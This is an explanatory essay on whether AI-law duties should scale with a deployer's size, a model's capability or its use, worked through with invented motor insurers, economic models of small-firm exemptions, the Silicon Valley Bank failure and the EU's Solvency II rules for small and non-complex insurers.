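# Scaling AI Obligations to the Deployer's Size or to the Model's Capability

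## Size, capability and the duties of a firm that uses AI

AI regulation governs how companies build artificial intelligence and how other organisations use it. Its duties, such as testing a system or reporting an accident to a regulator, usually apply only to companies that meet a condition set in the law, called a trigger. The trigger may be employing more than a set number of people, training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, or using AI for a listed purpose.

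The law distinguishes the developer (a "provider" in EU law), which builds a model or AI system, from the deployer, a firm or public body that uses one in its own work, such as an insurer that lets AI decide claims. When an insurer had to build its own software and hire people to run it, its size was a rough guide to how much that software could do. Now an insurer with a few dozen employees can rent the same model as a multinational. Many rules still lighten the duties of small firms, mainly to spare them compliance work that large companies absorb more easily. EU insurance law and the EU's AI Act both do this, and US states have tried it too.

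The reliefs are based on proportionality, the principle that duties should match the risk. In practice, legislators often apply it by giving small firms lighter duties, which matches duties to risk only where small firms pose small risks.

Renting AI models is already common in insurance. EIOPA (2026), the EU's authority for insurance and occupational pensions, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. They relied heavily on outside suppliers, either buying finished products or building on models that someone else had trained. Some 27% used those models without retraining them or connecting them to the firm's own documents, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). EIOPA's *Impact Assessment of Opinion on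 AI governance and risk management* (2025) had already listed concentration as a risk, because relatively few companies supply the underlying technology. A fault in one popular model could affect many insurers at once, including small ones.

### From model developer to customer

A customer who claims for a dented car deals only with the insurer, but several companies may have helped produce the answer. A model developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic trains a general-purpose model. A software vendor connects the model to claims files and a payment system, writes its standing instructions and sells the product to insurers. The insurer decides what the product may do on its own and runs it on real claims. Nearly all AI deployments depend on computing power from cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, according to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an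 analysis of AI supply chains.

The product is increasingly an AI agent, a system that takes actions, such as making payments or sending messages, as well as producing text. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, write that agents plan and adapt over long sequences of actions with limited human oversight. An agent's delegated authority consists of the actions and decisions its deployer lets it take without a person's approval.

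The names for these roles vary between authors. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), for example, the "deployer" is the firm that adapts the model for a particular purpose, here the vendor, and the insurer is a "user". Under the AI Act, the insurer is the deployer. One company can also hold two roles. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, records who used the system and who supplied the part through which the harm came, and enters a company twice if it did both. A large insurer that builds its own agent would therefore appear twice, while a small insurer that rents one would appear once, alongside its suppliers.

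Knowledge is also scattered along the chain. The model developer knows most about how the model behaves in general, but may not know that an insurer is using it to read repair estimates. The insurer knows its claims and customers, but may be unaware of weaknesses the developer found in testing. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, no single company has a complete picture of how the whole system works. This was less of a problem with older software. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) says that systems built for one task typically came from a tightly integrated process, from preparing the data to building the model. That left fewer companies to ask when something went wrong.

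For some risks, the best arrangement is for the model developer to do all the safety work before anyone else uses the model. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of stopping an agent from reproducing sensitive training data, which one developer can do more reliably than hundreds of vendors with overlapping safeguards. Other risks appear only when someone gives the model particular tools in a particular workplace. In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude run a small vending business in its own offices. The first attempt lost money, partly because the agent kept selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, did much better there. But the same system lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, so its success in one office was a poor predictor of its performance in another. The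 losses stayed small because the agent controlled only a vending business.

The law divides duties among companies in the supply chain roughly according to what each can see and change. Model developers test for dangerous capabilities and give vendors documentation about the model's limits. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for the most capable models, developers should also test how a model behaves inside an agent with access to tools, and collect incident reports once the model is in use. Vendors test the finished product and write its instructions.

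The insurer has more duties than its place near the end of the chain might suggest. Under EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025), which is guidance to national supervisors on how existing insurance law applies to AI, insurers should keep records of data and methods, and test high-impact uses before and after release. They should also train staff well enough to oversee the system, and give customers a way to complain. They should tell customers when they are dealing with an AI system and, if a customer asks, explain in plain language how it influenced a decision that matters to them. Only the insurer can do some of this, because it employs the people who can overrule a refused claim and will often be the first company to hear that a refusal was wrong.

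EIOPA holds insurers "ultimately responsible" for the AI they use, even when they buy it from a vendor, and expects them to get information and assurances from the supplier about what the system can do and where it fails. If the supplier withholds details as trade secrets, the insurer should compensate with contract terms, outside audits or its own tests. BETTER FINANCE, a European group that represents users of financial services, also argued that customers should be able to hold the insurer liable whether it developed the system or only deployed it, because the distinction is irrelevant to them.

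That makes sense for the customer but is difficult for a small deployer. A firm with no AI engineers will struggle to audit a supplier many times its size, and it has little leverage to negotiate contract terms. Gardhouse and colleagues point to US experience with ordinary software, where suppliers sometimes pushed risk management onto users who had no practical control over the risk.

Every deployer, however small, can still decide how much authority to delegate. *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority told firms in November 2026 that AI agents need clear limits to keep consumers safe. An insurer, for example, can cap what a model may pay out without understanding how the model was trained.

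### Three families of trigger

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) sorts the possible triggers by whether they measure the company, the model, or the model's use.

A trigger based on the company looks at staff, revenue, premiums or spending, and it matters a great deal whether that company develops the model or deploys it. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour a trigger that would cover developers that spend, for instance, more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An argument for that trigger does not support an exemption for insurers with low premiums, which measures the deployer. A developer's budget has some connection with how powerful its models are, but a deployer can rent its model, so its premiums have almost no connection with the model's power.

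Triggers based on the model are meant to track its capability, meaning what it can do, including how long and how independently it can work on a task. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators have mostly used training compute instead, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. It is measured in FLOP (floating-point operations) and written as a power of ten, such as 10^25. Toner and Fist set out the reasoning in 2023, in a summary of a series of workshops on the subject. For a given type of model, more training compute went with more capability. Compute was also fairly easy to define and check, and because the biggest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, a high threshold automatically excluded smaller developers. Toner and Fist doubted that compute would be enough in the long run, and listed measures that might supplement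 it, including scores on standard tests and a model's number of users.

The third family of triggers depends on what the AI is used for, regardless of the company or the model. The AI Act's "high-risk" category, for example, is a list of sensitive purposes that includes pricing life and health insurance for individuals but not handling motor claims. This kind of trigger suits software with one job. It suits an agent less well, because the same agent can answer a customer's letter and price a policy. Gardhouse and colleagues note that it is hard to specify the purpose of such a system in advance.

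Legislators care in every case about risk, meaning how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how many people it would reach. Neither a balance sheet nor a training log shows this directly, so each trigger is a proxy, something easy to measure that stands in for risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to proxies as such, since the law relies on them all the time. The problem is how far a particular proxy diverges from the risk it represents.

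A proxy can catch harmless cases or miss harmful ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate the first problem with HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that had a material effect on access to things like jobs, banking or insurance. They argue that, read literally, the bill might have covered an employer that posted a vacancy on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the post. The bill exempted small businesses, so it combined a size trigger with a use trigger. A size test misses harmful cases if it excuses a small firm whose agent wrongly refuses hundreds of claims.

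Lowering the threshold leaves fewer customers exposed to harms that no rule covers, but it imposes pointless paperwork on more firms. Raising it does the reverse. To reduce both errors, legislators need a proxy that tracks the risk more closely.

Companies also adapt to thresholds. US financial institutions have to report transactions above $10,000. Toner and Fist note that many people responded by splitting large transactions into smaller ones, and they expected AI developers to become similarly inventive in how they count compute.

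Lawmakers can choose the trigger for a law separately from the duties it imposes. A law could use training compute to decide which developers it covers, then regulate matters unrelated to any one model, such as how the company vets its staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan discuss such combinations. An objection to the trigger is therefore not necessarily an objection to the duties, or vice versa.

### Two insurers and four cases

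The triggers are easier to compare on a single set of facts. The two insurers below and all their figures are invented. Insurer A is a small motor insurer. Insurer B is also a motor insurer and is 100 times larger by every measure.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 45 | 4,500 |
| Motor premiums a year | EUR 40 million | EUR 4 billion |
| Policies | 100,000 | 10 million |
| Claims a year | 8,000 | 800,000 |

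Either insurer can handle its claims with one of two systems. The first is an old statistical model that scores each new claim, for instance for the likelihood of fraud, using a formula fitted to past claims. It cannot write to anyone or move money. A claims handler looks at the score and decides. Such a simple model may not count as AI under EU law, but EIOPA points out that insurance law calls for adequate governance of mathematical models either way.

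The second system is an agent that a vendor has built on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models available. The agent reads the claim, the photographs and the repair estimate, checks them against the policy, writes to the customer and decides whether to pay. It can pay up to EUR 5,000 on a claim without anyone's approval. A and B would rent the same agent and set the same limit.

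That makes four cases: A with the scoring model, A with the agent, B with the scoring model and B with the agent. In one variant, A also sells health insurance and lets the agent set the price, a use on the AI Act's high-risk list.

The agent goes further than most insurers had when EIOPA surveyed them. According to DLA Piper, only 84 of the 957 AI uses they reported were agentic, and most of those were at an early stage. But vendors are selling agentic systems. In September 2026, CLARA Analytics launched what it calls "an end-to-end AI workforce" for complex casualty and workers' compensation claims, according to Claims Journal's *Agentic Intelligence for Claims Dominates New Tech Launches* (2026). A month later, a survey by Sapiens, another software vendor, found that 87% of insurers were prioritizing agentic AI and 16% had adopted it, according to Beinsure's *Sapiens Insurance AI Maturity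 Index* (2026). The adoption figure is low enough to be believable, but Sapiens has an interest in reporting that insurers are prioritizing agentic AI.

In their pure form, the three families of trigger divide the four cases differently. A test of the deployer's size separates A from B regardless of the software, so A's duties stay the same when it replaces the scoring model with the agent. A capability test separates the agent from the scoring model but treats A and B alike, although B has 100 times as many customers whom a faulty agent could harm. The duties that a capability test triggers also usually fall on the model's developer. A test of use treats all four cases alike, because they all involve motor claims, until A starts to price health cover.

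## Why small firms get lighter rules, and when that goes wrong

There is a good economic case for giving small firms lighter rules, even if they can cause harm. A size test may therefore be justified in leaving Insurer A's duties unchanged when it switches to the agent, even though this looks like an oversight.

### The case for exemptions

Suppose a rule requires every insurer to hire an outside expert each year to test its claims software, and the test costs EUR 200,000 whatever the insurer's size. Insurer A, with 100,000 policies, pays EUR 2 per policy, while Insurer B, with 10 million, pays 2 cents. If both pass the cost on, A's customers pay more for the same protection and some will move to B. Enough rules of this kind would protect large incumbents from competition.

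According to AcaWiki's summary of *Does Size Matter?*, an economic analysis of small-business exemptions, earlier research found that compliance costs large firms proportionately less, even after firms have had time to adjust to a new rule. A rule's benefits also grow with the size of the firm, because a larger firm has more customers or workers to protect.

Supervisors face fixed costs too. *Small Businesses and Workplace Fatality Risk* (2006), by John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, gives an example from workplace safety. American workplaces with fewer than 20 workers average eight. Even if each of those eight faced five times the usual risk, an inspector would prevent more harm by visiting a workplace with more than 40 people, assuming that an inspection cuts risk by the same proportion everywhere. A visit to a workplace with 20 workers also probably takes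 more than a fifth as long as a visit to one with 100. OSHA, the US workplace-safety regulator, exempts workplaces with fewer than 11 workers from routine inspections.

### The break-even size

The fixed-cost argument also indicates where the exemption should stop. Let a duty cost each firm a fixed sum *F* a year, plus a running cost *c* for each customer, and let it prevent harm worth *b* per customer. For a firm with *N* customers, the duty prevents harm worth *bN* and costs *F* + *cN*. It is worth imposing when *bN* is larger than *F* + *cN*, which is the same as

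*N* > *F* / (*b* − *c*)

provided that *b* is larger than *c*. If it isn't, the duty loses money on every customer and no firm is big enough to justify it.

With the old scoring model, a claims handler makes every decision, so the EUR 200,000 test has less harm to prevent. If it prevents EUR 2 of harm per customer after running costs, counting each policy as one customer, it breaks even at 200,000 / 2 = 100,000 customers, exactly the size of Insurer A. With the agent, a fault can lead to a refused claim or a wrong payment before anyone looks. If the test then prevents EUR 20 of harm per customer, the break-even size falls to 10,000. All these figures are invented, but they show how much the right threshold depends on the software.

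| Customers | Net benefit of the duty at EUR 2 per customer | Net benefit at EUR 20 per customer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −EUR 180,000 | 0 |
| 90,000 | −EUR 20,000 | EUR 1.6 million |
| 100,000 | 0 | EUR 1.8 million |
| 10 million | EUR 19.8 million | EUR 199.8 million |

If legislators set the exemption at 100,000 customers when everyone used scoring models, they spared an insurer with 90,000 customers a duty that would have wasted EUR 20,000 a year. Once that insurer rents the agent, the same exemption gives up EUR 1.6 million a year.

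A more capable AI lowers the threshold only if the harm a duty prevents grows faster than the cost of the duty. Testing an agent that writes letters and moves money is more work than checking a formula, and if the fixed cost rose to EUR 2 million, the break-even size would return to 100,000. *b* measures the harm the duty prevents, which may be far less than the harm the agent could do, so a dangerous agent doesn't justify making a small insurer fill in a form that nobody reads.

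Each duty also has its own break-even size. Keeping a log of the agent's payments might have a fixed cost of EUR 2,000. If the log is worth EUR 2 per customer, the duty is worth imposing on any firm with more than 1,000 customers. The fixed-cost argument therefore supports excusing small firms from expensive duties, but it is a poor reason to excuse them from every duty.

### Firms that stay small on purpose

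The formula treats each firm's size as fixed. In *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions*, Kaplow (2017) works out what happens when firms can shrink, grow or close in response to the rule, and finds some odd results.

In Kaplow's model, firms differ in efficiency, and the regulator can see each firm's output but not its efficiency. Each unit sold harms others by *h*<sub>N</sub> if the firm is exempt and by a smaller amount, *h*<sub>R</sub>, if it complies. Compliance has a fixed cost and a cost per unit. The regulator sets an output threshold, and only firms above it have to comply. The most efficient firms grow well past the threshold and comply, while the least efficient would have stayed below it anyway. Firms in the middle, which would otherwise have been somewhat larger, hold their output exactly at the threshold.

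Economists usually treat that clustering as waste. Kaplow shows that it can be useful, because a firm that shrinks has less output that can cause harm. Suppose an insurer that complies has 80,000 policies and each causes EUR 5 of harm, or EUR 400,000 in total. If it cuts back to 50,000 policies to become exempt and harm per policy rises to EUR 7, total harm falls to EUR 350,000. But if harm per policy rises to EUR 12, total harm rises to EUR 600,000.

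Compliance costs matter less in this model than in the break-even formula. Some firms are indifferent between complying at a large size and shrinking to avoid the rule. If such a firm shrinks, it saves the compliance costs but gives up an equal amount of profit, so the only net effect is the change in harm. Higher compliance costs still affect which firms are indifferent, but they don't necessarily justify a higher exemption.

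The best exemption may even be zero, however expensive compliance is. An exemption lets in firms that could not survive if they had to comply. These are the least efficient firms, so they add little value, and everything they sell does the full unregulated harm. If that harm is large enough, society is better off without them. Both Kaplow's model and the simple formula imply that the exemption should be lower when unregulated output does more harm. This is the most important result for an insurer deciding how much authority to give an agent.

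The benefit of firms shrinking probably doesn't carry over to motor insurance. Drivers have to be insured, so the 30,000 customers the shrinking insurer gives up will buy policies elsewhere, and some of the harm will move with them. Kaplow's model also assumes that all exempt firms do the same harm per unit, so two insurers with 50,000 policies each would count as identical even if one used a scoring model and the other an AI agent.

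The clustering in Kaplow's model also happens in practice. Many French labour laws begin to apply at 50 employees, and an unusually large number of French firms stay just below that size. In *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. They estimated that the laws were equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They put the welfare loss at 3.4% of GDP given how rigid French wages are, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost most, large firms lost less, and small firms gained.

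Those figures are for a large body of labour law, so a single AI duty with the same threshold would distort much less. But duties add up. Kaplow quotes a study of Portugal which found that firms' growth slowed as small costs accumulated, rather than stopping at any one size.

AI also makes it easier to stay under a staff threshold. A French manufacturer that stops at 49 employees usually has to turn down work, but an insurer with 49 employees can give its next thousand claims to an AI agent and keep growing without losing its exemption. A headcount threshold would therefore reward firms for delegating more decisions to AI, which is close to the opposite of what an AI law should do.

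### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they do

Kaplow finds that the government could make compliance voluntary if it could charge every firm for the harm its output caused, at separate rates for firms that comply and firms that don't. Firms would then comply whenever that cost less than paying for the extra harm. Governments rarely have such precise taxes. The closest thing in ordinary law is liability, which requires firms to compensate people after harming them.

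Liability gives a firm too little reason to be careful if the firm cannot pay in full what it would owe, because it can lose no more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses such "judgment proof" injurers.

If an agent leaked 100,000 customer files at a cost to customers of EUR 200 each, the total harm would be EUR 20 million. A safeguard costing EUR 50,000 a year that cut the yearly chance of such a leak from 2% to 1% would prevent EUR 200,000 of expected harm a year, so it would be well worth buying. A company with EUR 30 million in assets would buy it, but one with EUR 4 million would not, because it can lose at most EUR 4 million, and cutting the chance of that loss by one percentage point is worth only EUR 40,000 a year to the company.

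This argument conflicts with the fixed-cost one. Liability deters firms with few assets the least, so they need more regulation in advance, yet they tend to be the small firms that legislators exempt. Kaplow notes this irony in a footnote and cites a study by Ringleb and Wiggins that found a large increase in the number of small companies in hazardous industries where liability applied. One possible reason is that large companies prefer to leave dangerous work to firms with too few assets to be worth suing.

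Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, examines legislators' two standard responses to the problem. They can require a minimum level of assets, which gives every firm something to lose but may shut out small firms whose work is worth having. Or they can require liability insurance, which improves incentives if the insurer can see how careful the firm is and set the premium accordingly. If the insurer can't, a careless firm pays the same premium as a careful one, and compulsory insurance makes it less careful than before.

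An insurer covering AI liability could ask about the agent's payment limit, what its logs show and how often staff overrule it. But insurance has a discouraging record of disciplining small firms. Mendeloff and colleagues point out that small American employers have too few accidents for insurers to judge them on their own record, so their premiums for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work, don't fall even when they prevent injuries. A small deployer's AI record would also give an insurer too little to judge it by.

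EU law requires insurers to hold capital against unexpected losses, so Insurer A is less likely to be judgment proof than most other firms with 45 employees. Shavell's worry therefore applies less to insurers. But capital rules exist mainly to make sure that insurers can pay their claims. They do much less to stop an agent from wrongly refusing claims, since every refusal leaves the insurer with more money. Liability may not deter wrongful refusals either, if customers don't know that the refusal was wrong or the sum is too small to sue over.

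### Workplace deaths and the wrong kind of size

Workplace deaths are good evidence on whether small firms are more dangerous in practice, because deaths are hard to hide, while small firms are especially likely to leave minor injuries unreported. Mendeloff and colleagues used the 17,481 deaths that OSHA investigated between 1992 and 2001 to compare death rates by the size of the workplace and, separately, by the size of the company that ran it.

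Researchers expected small companies to have poor safety records because they lack in-house safety experts, pay lower fines and tend to employ younger, less experienced workers. Small workplaces did have the worst record. Except in retail, sites with fewer than 20 workers had 4 to 10 times the death rate of the safest size of site in the same sector. But among sites of a given size, company size made little difference overall, and among the smallest sites, the smallest companies had the lowest death rates. Small sites that belonged to medium-sized companies, with 20 to 999 employees, had the highest death rates, two to five times those at similar sites run by small or large companies, according to Insurance Journal (2006).

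In announcing the study, RAND (2006) suggested that the safety record of small companies with a single site might justify lighter regulation for them. That supports a narrower exemption than legislators usually write, because an exemption for every small workplace would include the dangerous branches of medium-sized companies. The study is limited because its data leave out most road crashes and assaults, which make up almost half of deaths at work, and because companies may choose small sites for their riskiest work.

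The researchers' only explanation for the safety of small companies was that the owner is often on site, which they admitted was speculation. It would be useful to know whether they are right, because an owner's presence might also make AI safer at small firms. Insurer A gets about 32 claims each working day, so its chief executive could read every refusal its AI agent issues that day. Nobody at Insurer B could do that with 3,200 claims. But a bad refusal may be harder to spot than a missing machine guard on a factory floor, because poor reasoning can look much like good reasoning.

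Researchers had known for years before the study that small workplaces were dangerous. Concluding that small companies were dangerous too would have confused workplace size with company size. Basing an AI law's obligations on a company's number of employees could be a similar mistake in measurement if the harm depends on how the company uses the agent. The study doesn't show how dangerous small AI deployers are.

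### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was large by ordinary standards, with $212 billion in assets when it failed in March 2023. But US banking law sorts banks into several tiers, and for years the bank was in one with lighter rules than it would have faced before 2018. The case shows what can happen when a firm's risks change faster than its regulatory category.

In 2018 Congress raised the size at which banks automatically face stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion, and let the Federal Reserve apply them from $100 billion. The Fed also raised its own threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion. The *Executive Summary* of the Fed's April 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank says that this delayed closer supervision of the bank by at least three years. The bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, yet the hours supervisors scheduled for it fell by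 more than 40% from 2017 to 2020, partly because of the pandemic. About eight people supervised it until 2021, when it moved up a tier and the team grew to 20. Even then, the rules allowed such a long transition that the Fed would not have stress-tested the bank until 2024.

The review also estimated how the bank would have fared under the old rules. They would have required it to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and it would have been about 9% short in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023. The Federal Reserve put the shortfalls at roughly $8 billion and $14 billion. Under the old capital rules, the bank's main capital ratio would have been 10.4% instead of 12.1%, still above the minimum.

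The bank probably would have failed even with the $14 billion, because depositors withdrew more than $40 billion on March 9 and managers expected to lose over $100 billion more the next day. The Fed argues more convincingly that the old rules might have made managers act sooner, by raising capital or holding different assets. It concedes in its review that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure", as quoted in RegReport's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023). It adds that the bank might have limited its growth to stay out of the stricter tier, much as French firms stop at 49 employees.

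Others put less of the blame on the tiers. The law firm Davis Polk noted that the Fed's inspector general blamed the tiers for weak supervision only for the period when the bank had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* reports the argument that ordinary standards, which apply to banks of every size, were more likely to have caught the problems.

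The dispute has since become political. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, ordered a new outside review. In a letter released by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), senators worried that the review would shift blame away from the deregulation Bowman had voted for. The review's first findings came out in September 2026. Fed staff knew, or should have known, about the bank's main weaknesses, according to Times of Oman's *Fed review finds supervisory delays contributed to Silicon Valley Bank failure* (2026). That reflects badly on the supervisors, but it doesn't rule out the size threshold as a cause, because the threshold helped determine how many supervisors there were.

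None of this is direct evidence about AI, and one bank failure can't separate the effects of bad rules from those of bad management, but two features of the case apply to AI deployers. First, size was a poor measure of what made the bank fragile, which was its large uninsured deposits from a close-knit group of technology firms and their investors. Second, stricter rules take time to apply. Silicon Valley Bank took about two years to triple in size, and some of the stricter rules still hadn't taken effect when it failed, whereas Insurer A could switch to the agent over a weekend.

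## How Solvency II decides which insurers are small and non-complex

Solvency II is the EU's main set of rules on insurers' financial soundness. Since 2016 it has required insurers to hold enough capital to survive a very bad year, meet governance standards, and report regularly to their national supervisor and the public. Supervisors must apply these rules in proportion to the "nature, scale and complexity" of the risks in an insurer's business. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2015/35* (2025) cites a 2021 evaluation which found that proportionality had not reduced the burden enough, especially for smaller firms.

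The EU responded by defining "small" and "simple". The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2025/2* (2025) amends Solvency II from 30 January 2027 and creates a new class called small and non-complex undertakings (SNCUs). An insurer that passes a list of mostly financial tests can join the class and use lighter rules without having to argue for each one.

### Insurers outside Solvency II

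Solvency II does not apply to some very small insurers. From 2027, an insurer can fall outside it with premiums of up to EUR 15 million a year and technical provisions (money set aside for future claims) of up to EUR 50 million. The previous limits were EUR 5 million and EUR 25 million. If the insurer belongs to a group, the group's technical provisions must also stay within EUR 50 million.

The 2009 directive's other conditions still apply. For example, an insurer generally can't leave Solvency II if it covers liability or sells more than a little reinsurance (insurance for other insurers). The law requires drivers to have liability cover, so most motor insurers sell it. Insurer A would therefore normally stay under Solvency II even if its premiums were EUR 10 million.

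Insurers outside Solvency II still face national rules, which each country can make just as strict. They can also keep their Solvency II authorisation, which lets them sell across the EU. According to a guide for Dutch insurers, the Verbond van Verzekeraars' *Handreiking SNCU-status* (2026), only a handful of Dutch firms fall between the old and new limits. Those firms can choose between the full licence and a simpler Dutch one.

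### The tests for an SNCU

Insurer A has EUR 40 million in premiums, so it is too big for the exclusion but well within the size limit for an SNCU. The table shows the tests for a non-life insurer, which covers things like cars, homes and accidents. The figures for Insurer A that did not appear earlier are invented too.

| Test | Limit | Insurer A |
|---|---|---|
| Non-life premiums a year | At most EUR 100 million | EUR 40 million |
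| Combined ratio, averaged over three years | Below 100% | 96% |
| Premiums from other EU countries | Below EUR 20 million or 10% of the total | None |
| Premiums from aviation, shipping, goods in transit, credit and surety insurance | At most 30% of non-life premiums | None |
| Capital required for investment risk | At most 20% of investments | 10% |
| Reinsurance accepted from other insurers | At most 50% of premiums | None |
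| Solvency Capital Requirement | Met | Met |

The combined ratio is claims and expenses as a share of premiums, after reinsurance. An insurer with a ratio below 100% makes a profit before counting investment income. The investment test uses the capital that Solvency II requires against losses from falling share prices, changing interest rates and similar market movements. If Insurer A has EUR 60 million invested, that capital can be at most EUR 12 million. The Solvency Capital Requirement is the total capital an insurer needs to survive a year so bad that it should happen only once in 200 years.

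The English text of the cross-border test requires cross-border premiums to be "lower than either" of the two limits, which could mean lower than one of them or lower than both. Under the Dutch guide's interpretation, one is enough, so Insurer A could earn EUR 19 million abroad, almost half its business, and still pass.

Life insurers face a limit of EUR 1 billion on technical provisions instead of the limit on premiums. They must also pass a test of how much they would lose if interest rates moved. Insurers with substantial life and non-life business must meet both sets of criteria. Captives, which companies set up to insure themselves, can qualify more easily. Other insurers must meet the criteria for two financial years in a row, except newly authorised ones, which supervisors assess on one year or on their business plan.

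In April 2026 EIOPA published its *Technical specification for the calculation of criteria for Small and Non-Complex Undertakings* (2026), which lists the figures insurers should take from their existing returns for each calculation. The test therefore takes little extra work and should give the same result in every country. EIOPA (2026) also expects the regime to free supervisors to concentrate on "more complex firms with higher risk profiles". Supervisors can do this only if the returns contain the figures needed to identify those firms.

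The industry has mostly complained that the tests leave some insurers out. Insurance Europe, the European insurers' federation, wanted to smooth the tests affected by interest rates over several years, so that a life insurer would not lose its status because of a market swing. It also wanted to exempt reinsurers from the limit on accepted reinsurance. That seems fair, since accepting reinsurance is a reinsurer's whole business and its share could never fall below the 50% limit.

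None of the tests concerns AI, software or outsourcing. An insurer can use a vendor's AI agent to handle all its claims and still count as non-complex, because "complex" here refers to its investments, its lines of business and where it sells.

### Two months to object

An insurer that meets the criteria notifies its national supervisor, sending evidence for each criterion and a list of the reliefs it expects to use. It also declares that it plans no strategic change in the next three years that would make it fail a criterion. Insurer A could truthfully sign that declaration and switch to the agent a few days later, because the switch does not in itself breach any criterion.

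The supervisor has two months to object, or four months for notifications made in the first six months of the regime. If it does not object in that time, the insurer becomes an SNCU. It can object only if the insurer fails one of the criteria, would fall short of its capital requirement without certain transitional allowances, or has more than 5% of the national life or non-life market. In a country with less than EUR 800 million in non-life premiums, Insurer A would exceed the 5% limit and its supervisor could object. The supervisor could not object on the ground that the agent was dangerous.

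Losing the status takes longer than getting it. If Insurer A grows past EUR 100 million in premiums in 2028, it has to tell its supervisor without delay, but it remains an SNCU through 2029. It loses the status in 2030 only if it still fails the test. The delay avoids reclassifying a firm after one unusual year. It also resembles the long transition that delayed stricter supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, although an SNCU is a far smaller firm.

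Dutch insurers could start notifying their supervisor on 1 October 2026, according to Verbond van Verzekeraars. The number of small and non-complex undertakings across the EU will be clear only after supervisors have processed the first notifications. Those in the Netherlands will all be non-life insurers, because no Dutch life insurer is small enough to qualify.

### What an SNCU gains

The reliefs mostly concern governance and reporting. The main ones are below, along with whether other insurers can apply for them.

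| Duty | Ordinary insurer | SNCU | Can others apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of risk management, actuarial work and compliance | A different person for each | One person can hold several roles or sit on the board | Yes |
| Review of written policies | Every year | At least every five years | Yes |
| Own-risk and solvency assessment | Every year | At least every two years | Yes |
| Narrative report to the supervisor | Every three years, or more often if the supervisor requires it | Every three years, or up to five with permission | For the three-year interval |
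| Plan for managing liquidity risk | Required of some insurers | Not required | Yes |
| Climate scenarios | Required if climate risk is material | Not required | No |
| Public report for market professionals | In full every year | Figures only, with a full report every three years | No |
| Audit of the published balance sheet | Required | Not required | No |

The own-risk and solvency assessment is the insurer's analysis of its risks and the capital it needs to bear them. The written policies cover risk management, internal control, internal audit, pay and, where relevant, outsourcing.

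Combining senior roles is probably the most valuable relief for a firm of 45 people, since it saves at least one senior salary. Internal audit must stay separate, and the insurer must manage conflicts of interest. Some other reliefs are worth little. For example, according to the Dutch guide, EIOPA's draft standard would require liquidity plans only from insurers with balance sheets of at least EUR 20 billion, so a small and non-complex insurer would hardly ever have needed one.

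These savings fit the economic case for exempting small firms from fixed costs, since a yearly policy review prevents very little harm if nothing has changed. The case is weaker once the insurer gives an AI agent authority over payments, because the policies may go out of date much faster.

### Insurers that have to apply

An insurer with EUR 101 million in premiums can still ask its supervisor for most of the same reliefs, but it has to explain why its risks justify them. EIOPA's *Technical advice on the implementation of the new proportionality framework* (2025) gives the reason for this second route. The SNCU criteria should generally work, but because "no assessment of individual risk profiles takes place", they may miss some insurers that are small and simple.

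EIOPA was concerned about simple insurers that fail the tests. The same weakness can also let a risky insurer pass if its risk comes from something the criteria don't measure. EIOPA nevertheless told the Commission that the method for classifying small and non-complex undertakings (SNCUs) was clear and comprehensive and needed no further detail.

The Commission set the conditions for other insurers in a delegated regulation, a law that fills in technical details of a directive. MLex's *EU rules to spur equity funding from Jan 30, 2027, published* (2026) reports that the regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 18 February 2026 and applies from the same date as the amended directive. According to the regulation's recitals, reproduced in Europalov's *Forsikringsdirektivet* (2026), the list of grounds for refusal is complete so that insurers can predict the outcome. In September 2025,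 Insurance Europe had asked for simpler conditions so that more firms could use the reliefs.

The conditions involve much more judgement than the SNCU tests. For instance, before one person can run both risk management and compliance, the supervisor has to conclude that the insurer can withstand its current and future risks and has a simple business model. The supervisor must also have no serious unresolved concerns about the insurer's governance. Anyone combining the roles needs enough skill and time, and keeping the roles separate must be disproportionately expensive. A size limit of EUR 2 billion in non-life premiums and 5% of the national market also applies, but the supervisor can waive it if it finds the insurer's risk low enough.

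An insurer just above the EUR 100 million threshold can still get most of the reliefs, so it has less reason to stop growing than a French firm with 49 employees. Insurer B, with EUR 4 billion in premiums, would need the waiver, and would struggle to show that it can't afford separate heads of risk and compliance.

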